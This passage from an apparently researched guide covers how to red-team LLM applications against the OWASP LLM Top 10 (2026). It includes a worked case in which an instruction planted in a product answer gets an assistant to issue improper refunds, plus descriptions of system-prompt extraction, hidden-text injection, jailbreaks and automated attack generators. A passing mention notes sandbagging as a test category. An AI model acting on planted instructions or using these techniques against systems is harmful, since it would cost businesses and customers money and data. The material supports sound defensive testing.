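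Separate columns help only if people fill them in the same way. No published study appears to have measured how consistently testers, or the models that now do much of this work, assign red-team findings to the categories of these catalogues. The method for such a study is well established. Two people label the same findings independently, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

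κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two testers sort 100 findings into prompt injection and disclosure, and agree on 76. If each tester files 60 percent under prompt injection and 40 percent under disclosure, they would agree on 52 percent by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With that much disagreement, a drop from 60 prompt injections in one report to 50 in the next might reflect a change of tester.

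Each category also needs an observable failure, such as a refund in the payments ledger for Excessive Agency. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a sister project, recommends looking for changes in the system's state when an attack targets the system's actions, because those changes are usually easier to detect than signs in the model's text. The lists built into tools have an advantage because each entry comes with a way to judge the result, though that judgment may be wrong.

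A test's scope has to include depth as well as categories. Sundar summarises a case study of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in coverage of their different implementations. The same can happen when a team testing an LLM application plants one instruction in one help page and tries no other route. OWASP advises testers to decide in advance which layers they will test, how deeply and with how many inputs, and to report untested categories as findings.

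A report also needs to name the version of the catalogue. LLM07:2025 is System Prompt Leakage, but LLM07:2026 is Misinformation, so "LLM07: passed" could refer to either. The version affects coverage figures too. ATLAS had 66 techniques in version 5.0.0 and 84 in version 5.1.0. A team that had tested 60 of the original 66 would have seen its coverage fall from 91 percent to 71 percent with the same tests.

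### A general list or a threat model

A threat model describes how a particular system could come to harm. To make one, the retailer would list everything the assistant reads, who can change each source, what each tool can do and how much harm the worst outcome could do. OWASP tells testers of agents to make a threat model before they start, and to adapt standard attacks to any system that is more than a generic chatbot. Its example is a car dealership's chatbot that an attacker persuades to quote a price. Most general lists would not treat a price as harmful output, but the dealership might have to honour it.

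A threat model also saves effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some small models cannot understand messages in encodings such as base64, so testing them with encoded attacks would probably waste time. They also point out that the same model can help a novelist in one product and summarise patient records in another, where it could do far more harm. A list based only on the model would treat the two products alike. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) similarly warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a banking chatbot's attack success rate can mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking.

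The argument for general lists is that they give teams a shared minimum. A threat model is limited by what its writers know, and a small retailer may employ nobody who has heard of attacks on embeddings. A list passes on what other organisations have learned. It also gives buyers and suppliers common terms for contracts and bug reports.

However, suppliers can meet this minimum with very different tests. One may test a category with a single prompt and another with 500 attacks adapted to the product. The shared vocabulary is useful, but comparing two suppliers requires the details of their tests.

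How much a list adds depends on what a team would overlook without it. An experiment could measure this by giving several teams the same application, planted with known flaws, and showing a list to only half of them. If the teams with the list found more of the flaws, the case for a shared minimum would be much stronger. If they found the listed flaws but missed more of the flaws specific to the application than the other teams did, the list would be narrowing their attention.

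Until someone runs that experiment, it makes sense to write the threat model first, then check it against a list and give a reason for every category the team leaves out. Starting with the list makes it too easy to stop once every category has a test. The later check takes little time and can catch serious omissions. The retailer's staff, for example, might spend a week thinking about stolen refunds, then reach Unbounded Consumption on the OWASP list and realise that nobody had set a limit on the assistant's monthly bill.

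## How is each of the ten risks tested?

To test any of the ten risks, a team needs an input, a definition of failure and a way to detect the failure. The input can be a chat message for prompt injection, or it might be a tampered model file, which no customer could send, for a supply-chain test. Testers can largely rely on messages and documents for four risks on the 2026 list: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, hidden context exposure and misinformation. For excessive agency, improper output handling, unbounded consumption and vector weaknesses, they also need access to the application's tools, display, cost meter or search index. Testing for supply-chain weaknesses and poisoning mostly means inspecting components, data and build processes.

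Other guides make similar divisions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) separates output testing from component testing in its starter kit for LLM applications. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate chapters on testing the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data.

### A procedure for prompt injection

The AI Exchange, a sister project of the LLM list, publishes OWASP's step-by-step procedure for testing prompt injection, and much of it also works for other risks. The team starts with a base set of known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool, and checks that it covers the main strategies, such as overriding instructions, confusing the model about its role and encoding text to disguise it. The team then sets aside any attack whose success would be acceptable. The retailer may not care whether a customer can make the assistant write a poem,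 but it should keep that attack on file in case the behaviour becomes a concern later, for example after someone shares an embarrassing screenshot.

Next, the team adapts the attacks to the product. It identifies which sensitive data could appear in the output, which statements would be unacceptable in this setting, and which actions the output can trigger. For the retailer, the team tries to make the application reveal customers' addresses, make false promises about returns, and misuse the refund tool.

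The team pairs each attack with a way to detect success. In one of OWASP's examples, the tester asks for someone's phone number and counts any series of digits in the reply as a leak. This rule is easy to automate but crude. It would count an order number as a leak and miss a phone number written in words. The retailer could instead give a made-up customer a unique phone number and search for that number in several formats. In OWASP's other example, the tester checks the application's actions. The tester hides an instruction in a support ticket as white text on a white background, then checks whether the application calls its password-retrieval tool and afterwards sends data outside. Some harmful outputs match no simple pattern, so a person or another model has to judge them.

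Testers should send attacks through the application rather than straight to the model, so that the attacks pass through the same filters as real input. For indirect injection, the team may have to build a test interface that feeds in text along the same route as untrusted data. If the retailer's delivery notes pass through a filter and a summariser before the model reads them, the test note should too.

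Next, testers vary each attack by replacing words with synonyms, changing the formatting or encoding the text. This mainly tests the filters, because a filter that catches one wording may miss another. The team then runs every attack several times, using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live product. If the staging copy had a £20 refund cap and the live one had a £100 cap, the test would understate the possible loss. Finally, the team assesses how much harm each successful attack could do, so that it can decide whether to release the product.

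OWASP also recommends testing ordinary, harmless inputs. A filter that blocked every message would stop every attack, but it would also stop the retailer's customers from getting help. If customers send 5,000 ordinary messages a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 2 percent of them would block 100. For applications that act through tools, OWASP advises confirming that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it. Otherwise, a tester who gets a £150 refund cannot tell whether the attack bypassed the refund cap or the cap was never switched on.

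HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that sells security training, recommends testing whatever could do the most damage first and chat jailbreaks last. That order suits the retailer, whose assistant can pay out money. It would be a poor choice for a chatbot that only talks to teenagers about their problems, because the chatbot's worst failures would be things it writes.

### What messages and documents can test

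Testers can try prompt injection (LLM01:2026) wherever an outsider can write something that the model will read. For the retailer, these routes include chat messages, delivery notes, photos of damaged goods and anything a customer says that the assistant saves for later, and each needs its own test. Some attacks depend on details that a person cannot see, such as invisible Unicode characters. *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that Forcepoint X-Labs catalogued ten indirect injections from real use in April 2026. They included text hidden with CSS, the code that controls a web page's appearance. To test hidden attacks like these, testers have to submit the original file, because retyping the visible words would remove the attack.

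OWASP warns that resistance to a single message does not predict resistance to gradual pressure over many messages, so long conversations need separate tests. To test notes that the application saves between conversations, the tester plants an instruction in one conversation, starts another and checks whether the instruction still has an effect.

To test for sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2026), testers can ask for confidential data directly or plant a document that instructs the model to reveal it. Using made-up customer records makes leaks easier to detect and avoids exposing real people. If a test turns up real personal data, HackerDNA advises testers to stop once they have shown the impact and to keep none of the data.

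The model's training data can leak too. HackerDNA describes a November 2023 attack, cited by OWASP, in which prompts made of repeated tokens led gpt-3.5-turbo to output more than 10,000 unique memorised training examples for about $200. The retailer could run a similar test on its rented model but could not remove anything the model had memorised. It has more control over leaks from its own documents, and HackerDNA considers these leaks more typical. In its example, a search component connected to a carelessly shared drive works as designed and returns a sensitive file. Testers should look for the made-up records in logs and tool requests as well as answers, which takes more access than a chat window provides.

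Testers can also use chat messages to check for hidden context exposure (LLM08:2026). They try to extract the system prompt and compare the result with the real one, since a model can invent a plausible prompt. Failed attempts are weak evidence that the hidden context is secure, and OWASP tells developers to assume that users can discover it. Reading the hidden context directly is quicker and more informative. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* recommends checking prompts and tool definitions for passwords, connection details and internal roles, and confirming that controls outside the model enforce the important rules.

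The retailer could then give a tester the whole hidden context and see what damage the tester can do with it. The finding is minor if the text reveals only that the assistant should be polite, but critical if it contains a working password for the order database. SecureFlag's severity scale has the same range.

Testing for misinformation (LLM07:2026) requires no attack. The retailer can write 200 realistic questions, take the correct answers from its written policies, and have a person or another model compare them with the assistant's answers. Some questions should have no answer in the help pages, to test whether the assistant admits uncertainty or passes the customer to an employee. Others should have a false premise, such as asking how to use a 60-day return period that does not exist.

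The team also has to test what other software does with a false answer. The retailer can make the courier's tracking service fail, then check whether the assistant records the parcel as lost and the warehouse system orders a replacement, because the chat reply might not show that error.

### Testing tools without the model

A test for excessive agency (LLM03:2026) can start before anyone sends a message. The team lists the assistant's tools and checks which account each one uses. If a tool meant only to read data has write access, HackerDNA counts that as a finding in itself.

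OWASP then advises testers to send tool requests to the software that is supposed to check them, without involving the model. For the retailer, the tester could send the refund service requests like those the assistant would produce, asking for £150, a negative amount, a refund on somebody else's order, or two £90 refunds on one £90 purchase. The service should reject the first three requests and the second £90 refund.

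The test leaves out the model because the model's refusals can hide a missing check. Suppose the refund service has no cap, and the £100 limit exists only in the system prompt. The model might follow the limit in every chat test, then ignore it when an attacker finds a better argument. A request sent directly to the service would expose the missing cap on the first attempt. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* says the receiving system should check every request against its security policy and not leave the model to decide what it may do.

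Direct tests also take fewer attempts. Ordinary code usually gives the same result each time, so most cases need one attempt, whereas the same attack through chat might need 20. Some cases still need repeated attempts, such as when two refund requests arrive at the same moment and both pass before the service records either. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, similarly recommends general-purpose API testing tools for sending malicious commands to an agent.

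The assistant's request can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. For example, it might refund a customer who asked for an exchange. To find this error, testers need to send the assistant realistic complaints in chat.

If an employee has to approve large refunds, the team should test that approval step too. OWASP suggests trying urgency, confusion and approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they approve so many. The retailer could mix five improper refunds with 95 proper ones and count how many of the five its staff approve.

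### A refund triggered by retrieved text

Suppose the retailer lets customers answer each other's questions on product pages, and the assistant's search includes those answers. Anyone with an account can then write text that may end up in the model's input. The team wants to know whether such text could trigger a refund.

The testers set up two accounts on the staging copy. The attacker's account has an £80 order that was delivered 90 days ago and never returned. The other account belongs to an honest shopper who asks an ordinary question about shoes. The application fails the test if the payments ledger shows a refund on the attacker's order.

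Testers first check that the assistant can refund a properly returned order and that the ledger records the refund. They also ask the shopper's questions 100 times before planting any text. If none of those conversations leads to a refund on the attacker's order, the planted text is the likely cause of any such refund that follows.

A tester then posts an answer containing the instruction through the public form. OWASP advises using the real route and confirming that the search finds the text before testing whether the model acts on it. Otherwise, a clean result might only mean that the model never saw the instruction. The attack text should also appear in documents that may not rank first, because real attackers cannot always control the ranking. In this example, the tester tries ten realistic questions, and the search returns the planted answer for four of them.

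The tester asks each of those four questions 25 times from the shopper's account, making 100 attempts, and resets the attacker's order after each one. The log shows that the model requests a refund in 12 attempts. In three of those 12, it gives an order number that does not exist, so the refund service rejects the request. The ledger shows nine refunds on the attacker's order.

The attack therefore succeeds 9 percent of the time when the search finds the planted text. If shoppers ask the ten questions equally often, and the six that don't retrieve the text never trigger a refund, the overall rate is 3.6 percent (0.4 × 0.09). A tester who pasted the instruction straight into the prompt would have missed the difference between these two rates. A tester who tried only a question that didn't retrieve the text would have recorded no successes.

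The tester sends two requests directly to the refund service to find out why it paid. The first uses the shopper's login to request a refund on the attacker's order, which the service should reject because the order belongs to someone else. The second uses the attacker's own login, and the service should reject it because the warehouse has no record of a return. If the service pays both, it is missing an ownership check and a return check. Adding only the ownership check would stop the attack through the shopper, but the attacker could still try to talk the assistant into paying.

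Once the developers have added both checks, the testers repeat the direct requests, the 100 conversations and the legitimate refund. The model may still request the improper refund about 12 times in 100, but the ledger should show no payment. The team should record the injection as contained, not fixed, because an attacker could use the same planted text to target a different tool.

This example also shows a limit of the "lethal trifecta", a design check by the software developer Simon Willison that HackerDNA recommends. An application fails the check if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate externally. HackerDNA writes that removing any one of these abilities blocks the high-impact attack route. That is a good rule for preventing data theft, but the refund attack needs only untrusted content and a tool that moves money.

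### Displays and costs

Improper output handling (LLM10:2026) depends on what other software does with the model's answer. The tester can replace the answer with harmless test code and see whether the receiving program runs it. This is faster than persuading the model to write the code, and it can reveal the flaw even if the model refuses. To test the retailer's chat window, the tester would substitute an answer containing the address of an image on a server the tester controls. If that server records a visit, the window has the image-loading flaw.

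HackerDNA recommends following the model's output to every place that displays or uses it, including browsers, log viewers, email templates and database queries. Each needs different test code. For example, a terminal may interpret ANSI escape sequences, which are hidden codes for changing colours or moving the cursor.

A text-only test could miss how EchoLeak, an attack demonstrated on Microsoft's Copilot, leaked secrets. Wiz explains that they left through rendered formatting, without the user clicking anything. A scanner that collects answers as plain text might record a suspicious address, but it would not detect a browser loading that address.

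To test for unbounded consumption (LLM06:2026), the team needs a cost meter. Giskard's *Denial Of Service*, a documentation page for a testing tool, describes a probe that tries to make an application produce very long responses or use excessive computing resources. Such a probe can trigger the problem from a chat window, but the team may not be able to see it there, because even a short reply can take a lot of work to produce.

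Suppose the retailer pays £5 per million tokens. An ordinary question that uses 2,000 tokens then costs one penny. A complicated question might lead the assistant to call the model 40 times with 20,000 tokens each time, which uses 800,000 tokens and costs £4. Under a limit of ten messages a minute, one attacker could run up £40 a minute, or £2,400 an hour. For this reason, according to Invicti, the 2026 entry calls for cost controls that count tokens, as well as spending caps and circuit breakers that stop a runaway agent.

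The team can test a spending cap safely by lowering it to £20 on the staging copy and sending expensive questions until it is reached. The team should agree the maximum cost in writing beforehand, particularly if an outside firm runs the test. The cap should stop the attacker without shutting out everyone else. If one account can use up the shared budget, the cap limits the retailer's spending but lets an attacker easily shut down customer service.

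Alarms also need testing. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the date, time and user of each request to help detect suspicious patterns, such as unusually frequent use. The same log could help the retailer notice someone collecting thousands of answers in order to copy a model. A tester can imitate this behaviour and measure how long the staff take to respond.

### The search index

Many vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09:2026) are mistakes in databases and permissions. *CVE-2026-26190*, a record from Croatia's computer emergency response team (CERT.hr), describes one in Milvus, a database for embeddings. Before versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, Milvus exposed its full programming interface on a management port without requiring a login. Anyone who could reach the port could change data and manage credentials. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Testers might never find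 it by sending chat messages, so a conventional security scan or a check of the installed version would be far more useful.

OWASP recommends several other tests of the index. In one, the tester gets a copy of the stored embeddings, as a thief with a stolen backup might, and tries to reconstruct the original text. In another, the tester forges a document's author or date to see whether the application trusts it more. If the retailer's assistant gives more weight to pages labelled "head office", the team needs to know who can add that label.

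Copies of deleted documents are easy to overlook. The retailer might remove an old returns policy from its website while a copy remains in the index or a temporary cache. To check for this, a tester can delete a page containing a made-up phrase, then search for the phrase. If the index still returns it, customers may also be getting the old policy.

### One customer's record reaching another

Suppose the retailer's index also includes summaries of past complaints, so that the assistant can refer to a customer's earlier problems. The testers create two fictional customers, Anna and Ben. Anna's record mentions a street name that appears nowhere else. They first check that Anna can retrieve her own record, because an index that returned nothing to anyone would appear secure.

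A tester then queries the index directly with Ben's credentials, using words close to those in Anna's complaint. The index should not return any part of her record. If it does, OWASP counts the test as failed even if the model does not use the text, because "the data has already left the trust boundary". In the retailer's case, the application would have sent Anna's record to the outside company that runs the model, and might also have copied it into a log.

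A refusal is also poor protection because the model's behaviour varies between attempts. If it revealed the record in 1 percent of independent attempts, Ben would have a 63 percent chance of getting it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Even if the direct query passes, the live application might search with a shared account that can read every customer's complaints, regardless of Ben's permissions. To check this, the tester chats through Ben's account and inspects the passages the search component retrieves for each message. The tester also sends Anna's order number directly to the order-lookup tool with Ben's login, and plants an instruction in a product answer telling the assistant to find Anna's complaint. After each attempt, the team searches the answers, tool requests and logs for the unusual street name.

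| Does the search return Anna's record to Ben? | Does Ben's answer contain it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | This attempt found no leak |
| Yes | No | Failure: only the model's behaviour kept the record from Ben |
| Yes | Yes | Failure: Ben has received Anna's record |
| No | Yes | Failure: the record came by another route, such as the order tool or a cache |

An application can leak information about a record without showing any of its text. HackerDNA warns that similarity search often covers the whole index before the application removes results the user isn't allowed to see. The number of results, their similarity scores or the response time can then reveal what other people's documents contain. The tester can search as Ben for Anna's unusual complaint, then for an equally unusual complaint that nobody has made. If any of these measurements differs consistently between the two searches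 over many repetitions, Ben can learn that somebody made the first complaint.

Tests limited to prompts miss many of these failures. OWASP attributes many of them to broken permissions and other configuration mistakes, and recommends that the team include both people who understand search systems and people who know how to attack software.

### Components and training data

A supply-chain test (LLM04:2026) starts with a list of everything the application gets from others, including models, adapters, software packages and hosted services. For each item, the team checks where it came from, who signed it and whether the installed copy matches the approved one. The team also checks file formats because, as HackerDNA points out, a Pickle model file can run code as soon as a program loads it. Safer formats reduce this danger, but an attacker can still build a backdoor into the model's calculations.

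Coding assistants create another route for attackers because they sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. Attackers can register the invented names and fill the packages with malicious code, which OWASP calls slopsquatting, according to HackerDNA. The retailer can test its defences by having a developer request an unapproved package and checking whether the build process blocks it.

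The team can also attack the build process by making a harmless change to the Polish-language adapter and putting the altered file where the application normally fetches updates. The application fails the test if the altered file reaches the staging copy without an alarm. Chatting with the assistant would be a poor way to detect the swap, because both versions might answer almost every question identically.

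Data and model poisoning (LLM05:2026) is hard to test for by observing a model's behaviour, for the same reason. OWASP recommends validating the model with a fixed set of inputs and acceptable outputs, which can show whether its normal behaviour has permanently changed. This works best when the poisoning affects many answers. If a backdoor responds to one phrase out of a million equally likely ones, a test with 10,000 different phrases has a 1 percent chance of including it.

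The team therefore also has to inspect the data and its history, including who supplied each training file, who can change it and whether anyone checked the changes. A retailer that rents its model can inspect any examples it uses for fine-tuning, but it has to rely on evidence from the supplier for the original training data. This inspection is worthwhile because, as HackerDNA notes, nobody can simply patch a poisoned model. The owner has to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it.

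Poisoned help pages are easier to test. On the staging copy, the tester asks the assistant 50 questions about returns, uses an ordinary employee's account to change the refund period from 30 days to 90, and then asks the same questions again. If correct answers fall from 49 to 6, the assistant is clearly relying on the false page, as expected, since it is supposed to use its help pages. It is more important to learn whether the retailer's review process stops the false page before it affects the answers customers see.

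### Which tests each risk needs

A testing tool can label a chat prompt with an OWASP identifier without testing most of the risk it refers to. Giskard's probe, for example, is labelled LLM10:2025, the 2025 edition's identifier for Unbounded Consumption, but a supplier with access only to the chat window can't read the retailer's bill or check its spending cap. A buyer should therefore ask what access the testers had for each category.

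| Risk in 2026 | Where the test input enters | What counts as failure | How to detect it | Are messages and documents enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | Chat, documents, images, saved notes | An instruction from the attacker changes an answer or action | Ledger, tool log, planted markers | Largely |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Chat, documents | Confidential data reaches someone with no right to it | Search for made-up records in answers, logs and tool requests | Largely, except for leaks through logs or timing |
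| 3. Excessive Agency | Direct tool requests, chat, approval requests | A tool has needless powers or carries out an improper action | Permission review, ledger | No |
| 4. Supply Chain | Build process, downloaded components | An altered or unapproved component reaches the application | Signatures, component list, build log | No |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | Training data, help pages | Corrupted data changes the application's behaviour | Data history, fixed validation questions | Only for some poisoned documents |
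| 6. Unbounded Consumption | Chat, long documents, repeated requests | Cost or delay exceeds the agreed limit | Cost meter, count of model and tool calls, alarms | No |
| 7. Misinformation | Ordinary questions, failed tool calls | A person or program could act on a false answer | Approved answers, records in connected systems | Largely |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Chat, direct review of the context | The context contains secrets or lets a user evade a control | Read the context and test the controls outside the model | Largely, but direct review is quicker |
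| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Search index, embedding database | The index returns or reveals forbidden data | Queries with different users' credentials, database scan | No |
| 10. Improper Output Handling | Test code in place of the model's answer | Another program runs the code or loads an outside address | Browser behaviour, log of a test server | No |

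## How do tools and people produce the attacks?

One person can write perhaps a few dozen good attacks in a day, while a program can send thousands overnight. Tools that write their own attacks follow roughly the same steps, and each step can narrow what the test covers without anyone noticing.

### From a category to an attack

The tool, or the person running it, starts by turning a category into concrete goals, such as the improper refund in the earlier test for Excessive Agency. A tool given only the category's name will produce generic goals. Many tools therefore prompt the user to describe the application. If the retailer's description leaves out the 30-day rule, the tool is unlikely to test it.

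A generator, usually another language model, then writes test inputs for each goal. It might write a complaint from an angry customer or a message from someone posing as a manager. Generators make mistakes. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that attacks AI agents through indirect prompt injection. Its generator may refuse to write an attack because the request looks malicious, leave a placeholder where the goal should be, or use a different technique from the one requested. AutoPI retries after a refusal and discards incomplete attacks. A team that doesn't check for such errors may report tests it never ran.

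Next, the tool varies each input, as a human tester would. With 50 goals, ten inputs for each goal and four versions of each input, the retailer would have 2,000 attacks, and sending each one five times would make 10,000 attempts. But if every input involves someone posing as a manager, all 10,000 attempts use the same basic technique.

In iterative tools, an attacking model reads each response and revises its next attempt. If the assistant replies that it refunds only returned goods, the next message might claim that the courier lost the returned parcel. In AutoPI, a judge model reads each failed attempt and picks a reason for the failure from a fixed list, such as the target having treated the planted text as ordinary data. The judge adds one sentence of explanation but does not suggest a remedy. The generator then receives a list of recent failures to avoid repeating and writes a different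 version in the same style.

This loop has advantages that a real attacker would rarely have. AutoPI's generator receives the user's request, and the tool is told after each attempt whether the attack worked and can try hundreds of times without being blocked. Damianakis and Psounis chose these conditions to expose as many weaknesses as possible, and they warn that their results do not estimate the risk in ordinary use. If such a tool breaks 40 percent of the retailer's test scenarios, that does not mean 40 percent of real attackers would succeed.

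### How the tools differ

Garak mostly sends prepared probes. Promptfoo and DeepTeam mostly use a model to write tests for the application that the user describes. PyRIT, an open-source framework from Microsoft, lets a team connect an attacking model, a target and a scorer, and run the conversation for many turns. Garak also includes some generated attacks, and the other three tools can also send prepared prompts. Search methods, which are more common in research, produce many candidate attacks and build on the promising ones. Some also train the attacking model by rewarding it for each success.

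| Method | Where the next attack comes from | What it does well | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes (garak) | A stored list | Compares two versions of an application | The product's own rules and newer attacks |
| Generated tests (Promptfoo, DeepTeam) | A model with a description of the product | Tests the product's own rules quickly | Rules that the description omits |
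| Orchestrated conversations (PyRIT) | A model that reads the conversation so far | Applies gradual pressure over many messages | Goals that nobody gave it |
| Search (AutoPI) | Earlier attempts and their results | Finds weaknesses in a well-defended target | Techniques that the search abandons or never tries |

Fixed probes are useful for comparisons. If the retailer sends the same 500 prompts before and after editing its system prompt, a large change in the results probably comes from the edit. But model developers can train on published attacks, so an old list becomes easier to pass.

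AutoPI's evaluation gives an idea of how much a fixed attack can miss. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistants that handle tasks such as banking and travel. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target, the benchmark's standard attack template broke 10.4 percent of the scenarios and the most successful adaptive attacker broke 84.1 percent. However, the adaptive attacker had up to 41 attempts at each scenario, while the template had one.

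A buyer often cannot tell which method a supplier uses. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), the warning signs in OWASP's criteria for choosing a supplier include stock jailbreak libraries passed off as original work and vague claims of one-click testing or complete coverage. Better signs include custom tests that find something new and long conversations that another tester can reproduce. The retailer could ask to see the attacks that a supplier wrote to test the retailer's refund rules.

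### Why a high success rate can mean one attack repeated

Many automated attackers are designed to maximize attack success rate (ASR). A search that keeps reusing whatever worked before will soon devote most of its attempts to a few techniques.

Suppose posing as a manager works on the retailer's assistant in 30 percent of attempts, while hiding an instruction in a photo and writing in Polish each work in 5 percent. A tool that posed as a manager in all 300 attempts would succeed 90 times on average, an ASR of 30 percent. A tool that tried each technique 100 times would succeed 40 times on average, an ASR of about 13 percent, but it would probably find all three weaknesses. After the run with the higher ASR, the developers might block false managers and think they had fixed the assistant.

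Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system from 2026. ASPIRE found 24 distinct vulnerabilities with an ASR of 45.5 percent when it only refined existing attacks, and 81 with an ASR of 40.0 percent when it only explored new ones.

In their own experiments, the attacker with the highest attack success rate was Climbing the Hill, a model its developers trained by rewarding successful attacks. More than 99 percent of its successful attacks included a claim of authority.

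Repetition is a particular problem when developers use the attacks to improve a defence. In an experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added machine-generated attacks, which clustered on two templates, to a model's defensive training. The training was supposed to make the model safer, but the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose modestly, from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. A retailer that tuned its message filter on hundreds of messages from people pretending to be managers could have the same problem.

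Large AI developers have had this problem too. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Google DeepMind rewards the system that attacks its Gemini 4 models for finding new ways to manipulate them, but not for rewording old ones.

### Measuring variety

AutoPI's remedy is to work through a list of techniques from PIAtlas, an earlier taxonomy by the same researchers. PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the planted text, which might, for example, imitate a system message or present the request as part of a story. AutoPI's version of the list has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

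For each scenario, AutoPI tries the standard template, then writes one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques. If none of these works, it reworks each failed injection up to three times. A scenario takes at most 529 attempts (1 + 132 + 3 × 132), and the tool normally stops at the first success. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web article and send the summary to a colleague. The attacker wants the assistant to send the colleague a phishing link. AutoPI succeeded on its seventh attempt, with planted text that looked like an error message.

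Damianakis and Psounis measure coverage as follows:

technique coverage = techniques with at least one successful attack / all techniques in the taxonomy

AutoPI was compared with several other attackers on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, including PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance. A scenario counted as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. The success rates below come from runs in which the adaptive attackers had the same computing limit, but the technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs.

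| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 10.4% | 5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining the standard template | 68.2% | 20 |
| AutoPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

The two AutoPI rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same generator and target. Even when both methods were limited to 529 attempts per scenario, refining the template broke 67.0 percent of the scenarios, far more than working through the taxonomy did. Refining the best attack is therefore the better way to find out whether an attacker can get in, but a team needs the wider search through the taxonomy to learn what to fix.

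AutoPI's lead over the other tools is less certain. Some of it appears only after many successes. In samples of 98 successes from each tool, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. AutoPI also takes its attacks from the same taxonomy the researchers used to measure coverage. To reduce this bias, they had a language model label each successful text without telling it which tool wrote the text.

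They also compared the texts' embeddings, which do not depend on the taxonomy. By that measure, PIMiner's attacks were at least as varied as AutoPI's overall, but AutoPI's were more varied in the scenarios where the standard template had failed, which matter more for a well-defended application.

Too few attacks succeeded against a stronger target, Claude Haiku 5.5, to rank the tools. AutoPI succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill in five each, and the standard template in four. The paper reports that AutoPI's attack success rate was 20 to 50 percent higher than its rivals', but that is a difference of only one or two scenarios and could easily be chance.

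Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure coverage by category. They use six, including data exfiltration, inappropriate tool use and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. Their program looks for up to 1,000 prompts with the highest total vulnerability score, while keeping the prompts varied and covering enough categories:

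category coverage = categories in which the best attack exceeds a set score / 6

The program starts with examples from vulnerability databases and research papers. A language model writes new prompts for each category, then repeatedly changes their words, sentence structure, context or method of attack. The program keeps a new prompt if it scores higher or adds variety.

Against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the program found 47 vulnerabilities across all six categories. Without the requirement for varied prompts, it found 39 in four categories, and the number of new attack patterns fell from 12 to 6. Without the requirement to cover the categories, the total fell only slightly, to 44, but those vulnerabilities were in only two categories.

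These figures need some caution because the paper gives two different results for the program without its step of repeated changes, 42 vulnerabilities in one table and 35 in another. It also describes a case of data exfiltration in which the model made up the personal details. An address invented by the retailer's assistant would not be a leak for the team to fix.

Neither kind of coverage describes a whole application. AutoPI varies how an attacker words an injection, but the benchmark fixes the attacker's goal and where the injected text appears. Wei and colleagues vary the category of attack but send their prompts to a model without a retailer's documents or refund service. The retailer could therefore score well on both measures without testing any customer photos.

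### An exercise in eight phases

People have to decide what to attack before a generator can be useful. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out an eight-phase method for the whole exercise. A draft was open for public comment in July 2026, and OWASP published Version 1.0 on 20 October. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase of the draft, and the table applies those phases to the retailer.

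| Phase | What the team does | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | Sets objectives, chooses people and agrees the rules | Permits refunds only on the staging copy |
| 2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Learns about the system's design and defences | Guesses which model it uses from the way it refuses requests |
| 3. Surface mapping | Charts every point where someone can reach or influence the system | Notices that delivery notes bypass the message filter |
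| 4. Exploitation | Carries out the attacks | Plants an instruction in a delivery note |
| 5. Persistence and escalation | Checks whether an attack outlasts the session or reaches restricted actions | Checks whether the instruction still works in the next day's chat |
| 6. Post-exploitation and impact | Measures the damage | Adds up the improper refunds and exposed addresses |
| 7. Evaluation and reporting | Scores the results in a way that others can reproduce | Reports the number of attempts and refunds, with logs |
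| 8. Post-engagement and remediation | Turns successful attacks into repeatable tests and monitoring rules | Repeats the attack before each release and sets an alarm for similar notes |

Automated generators mainly help with the fourth phase. A team that starts with one skips the work that would have uncovered the delivery notes. The team may also miss the fifth phase if the tool starts every attack in a fresh conversation.

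People also invent techniques that software can later repeat. The manual's appendix includes Echo Chamber, a jailbreak from NeuralTrust that gets a model to refer back to its own earlier answers until its safety behaviour weakens. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google both test their models with a fixed set of attacks that people wrote for a public competition.

### What Microsoft's testers had learned by 2025

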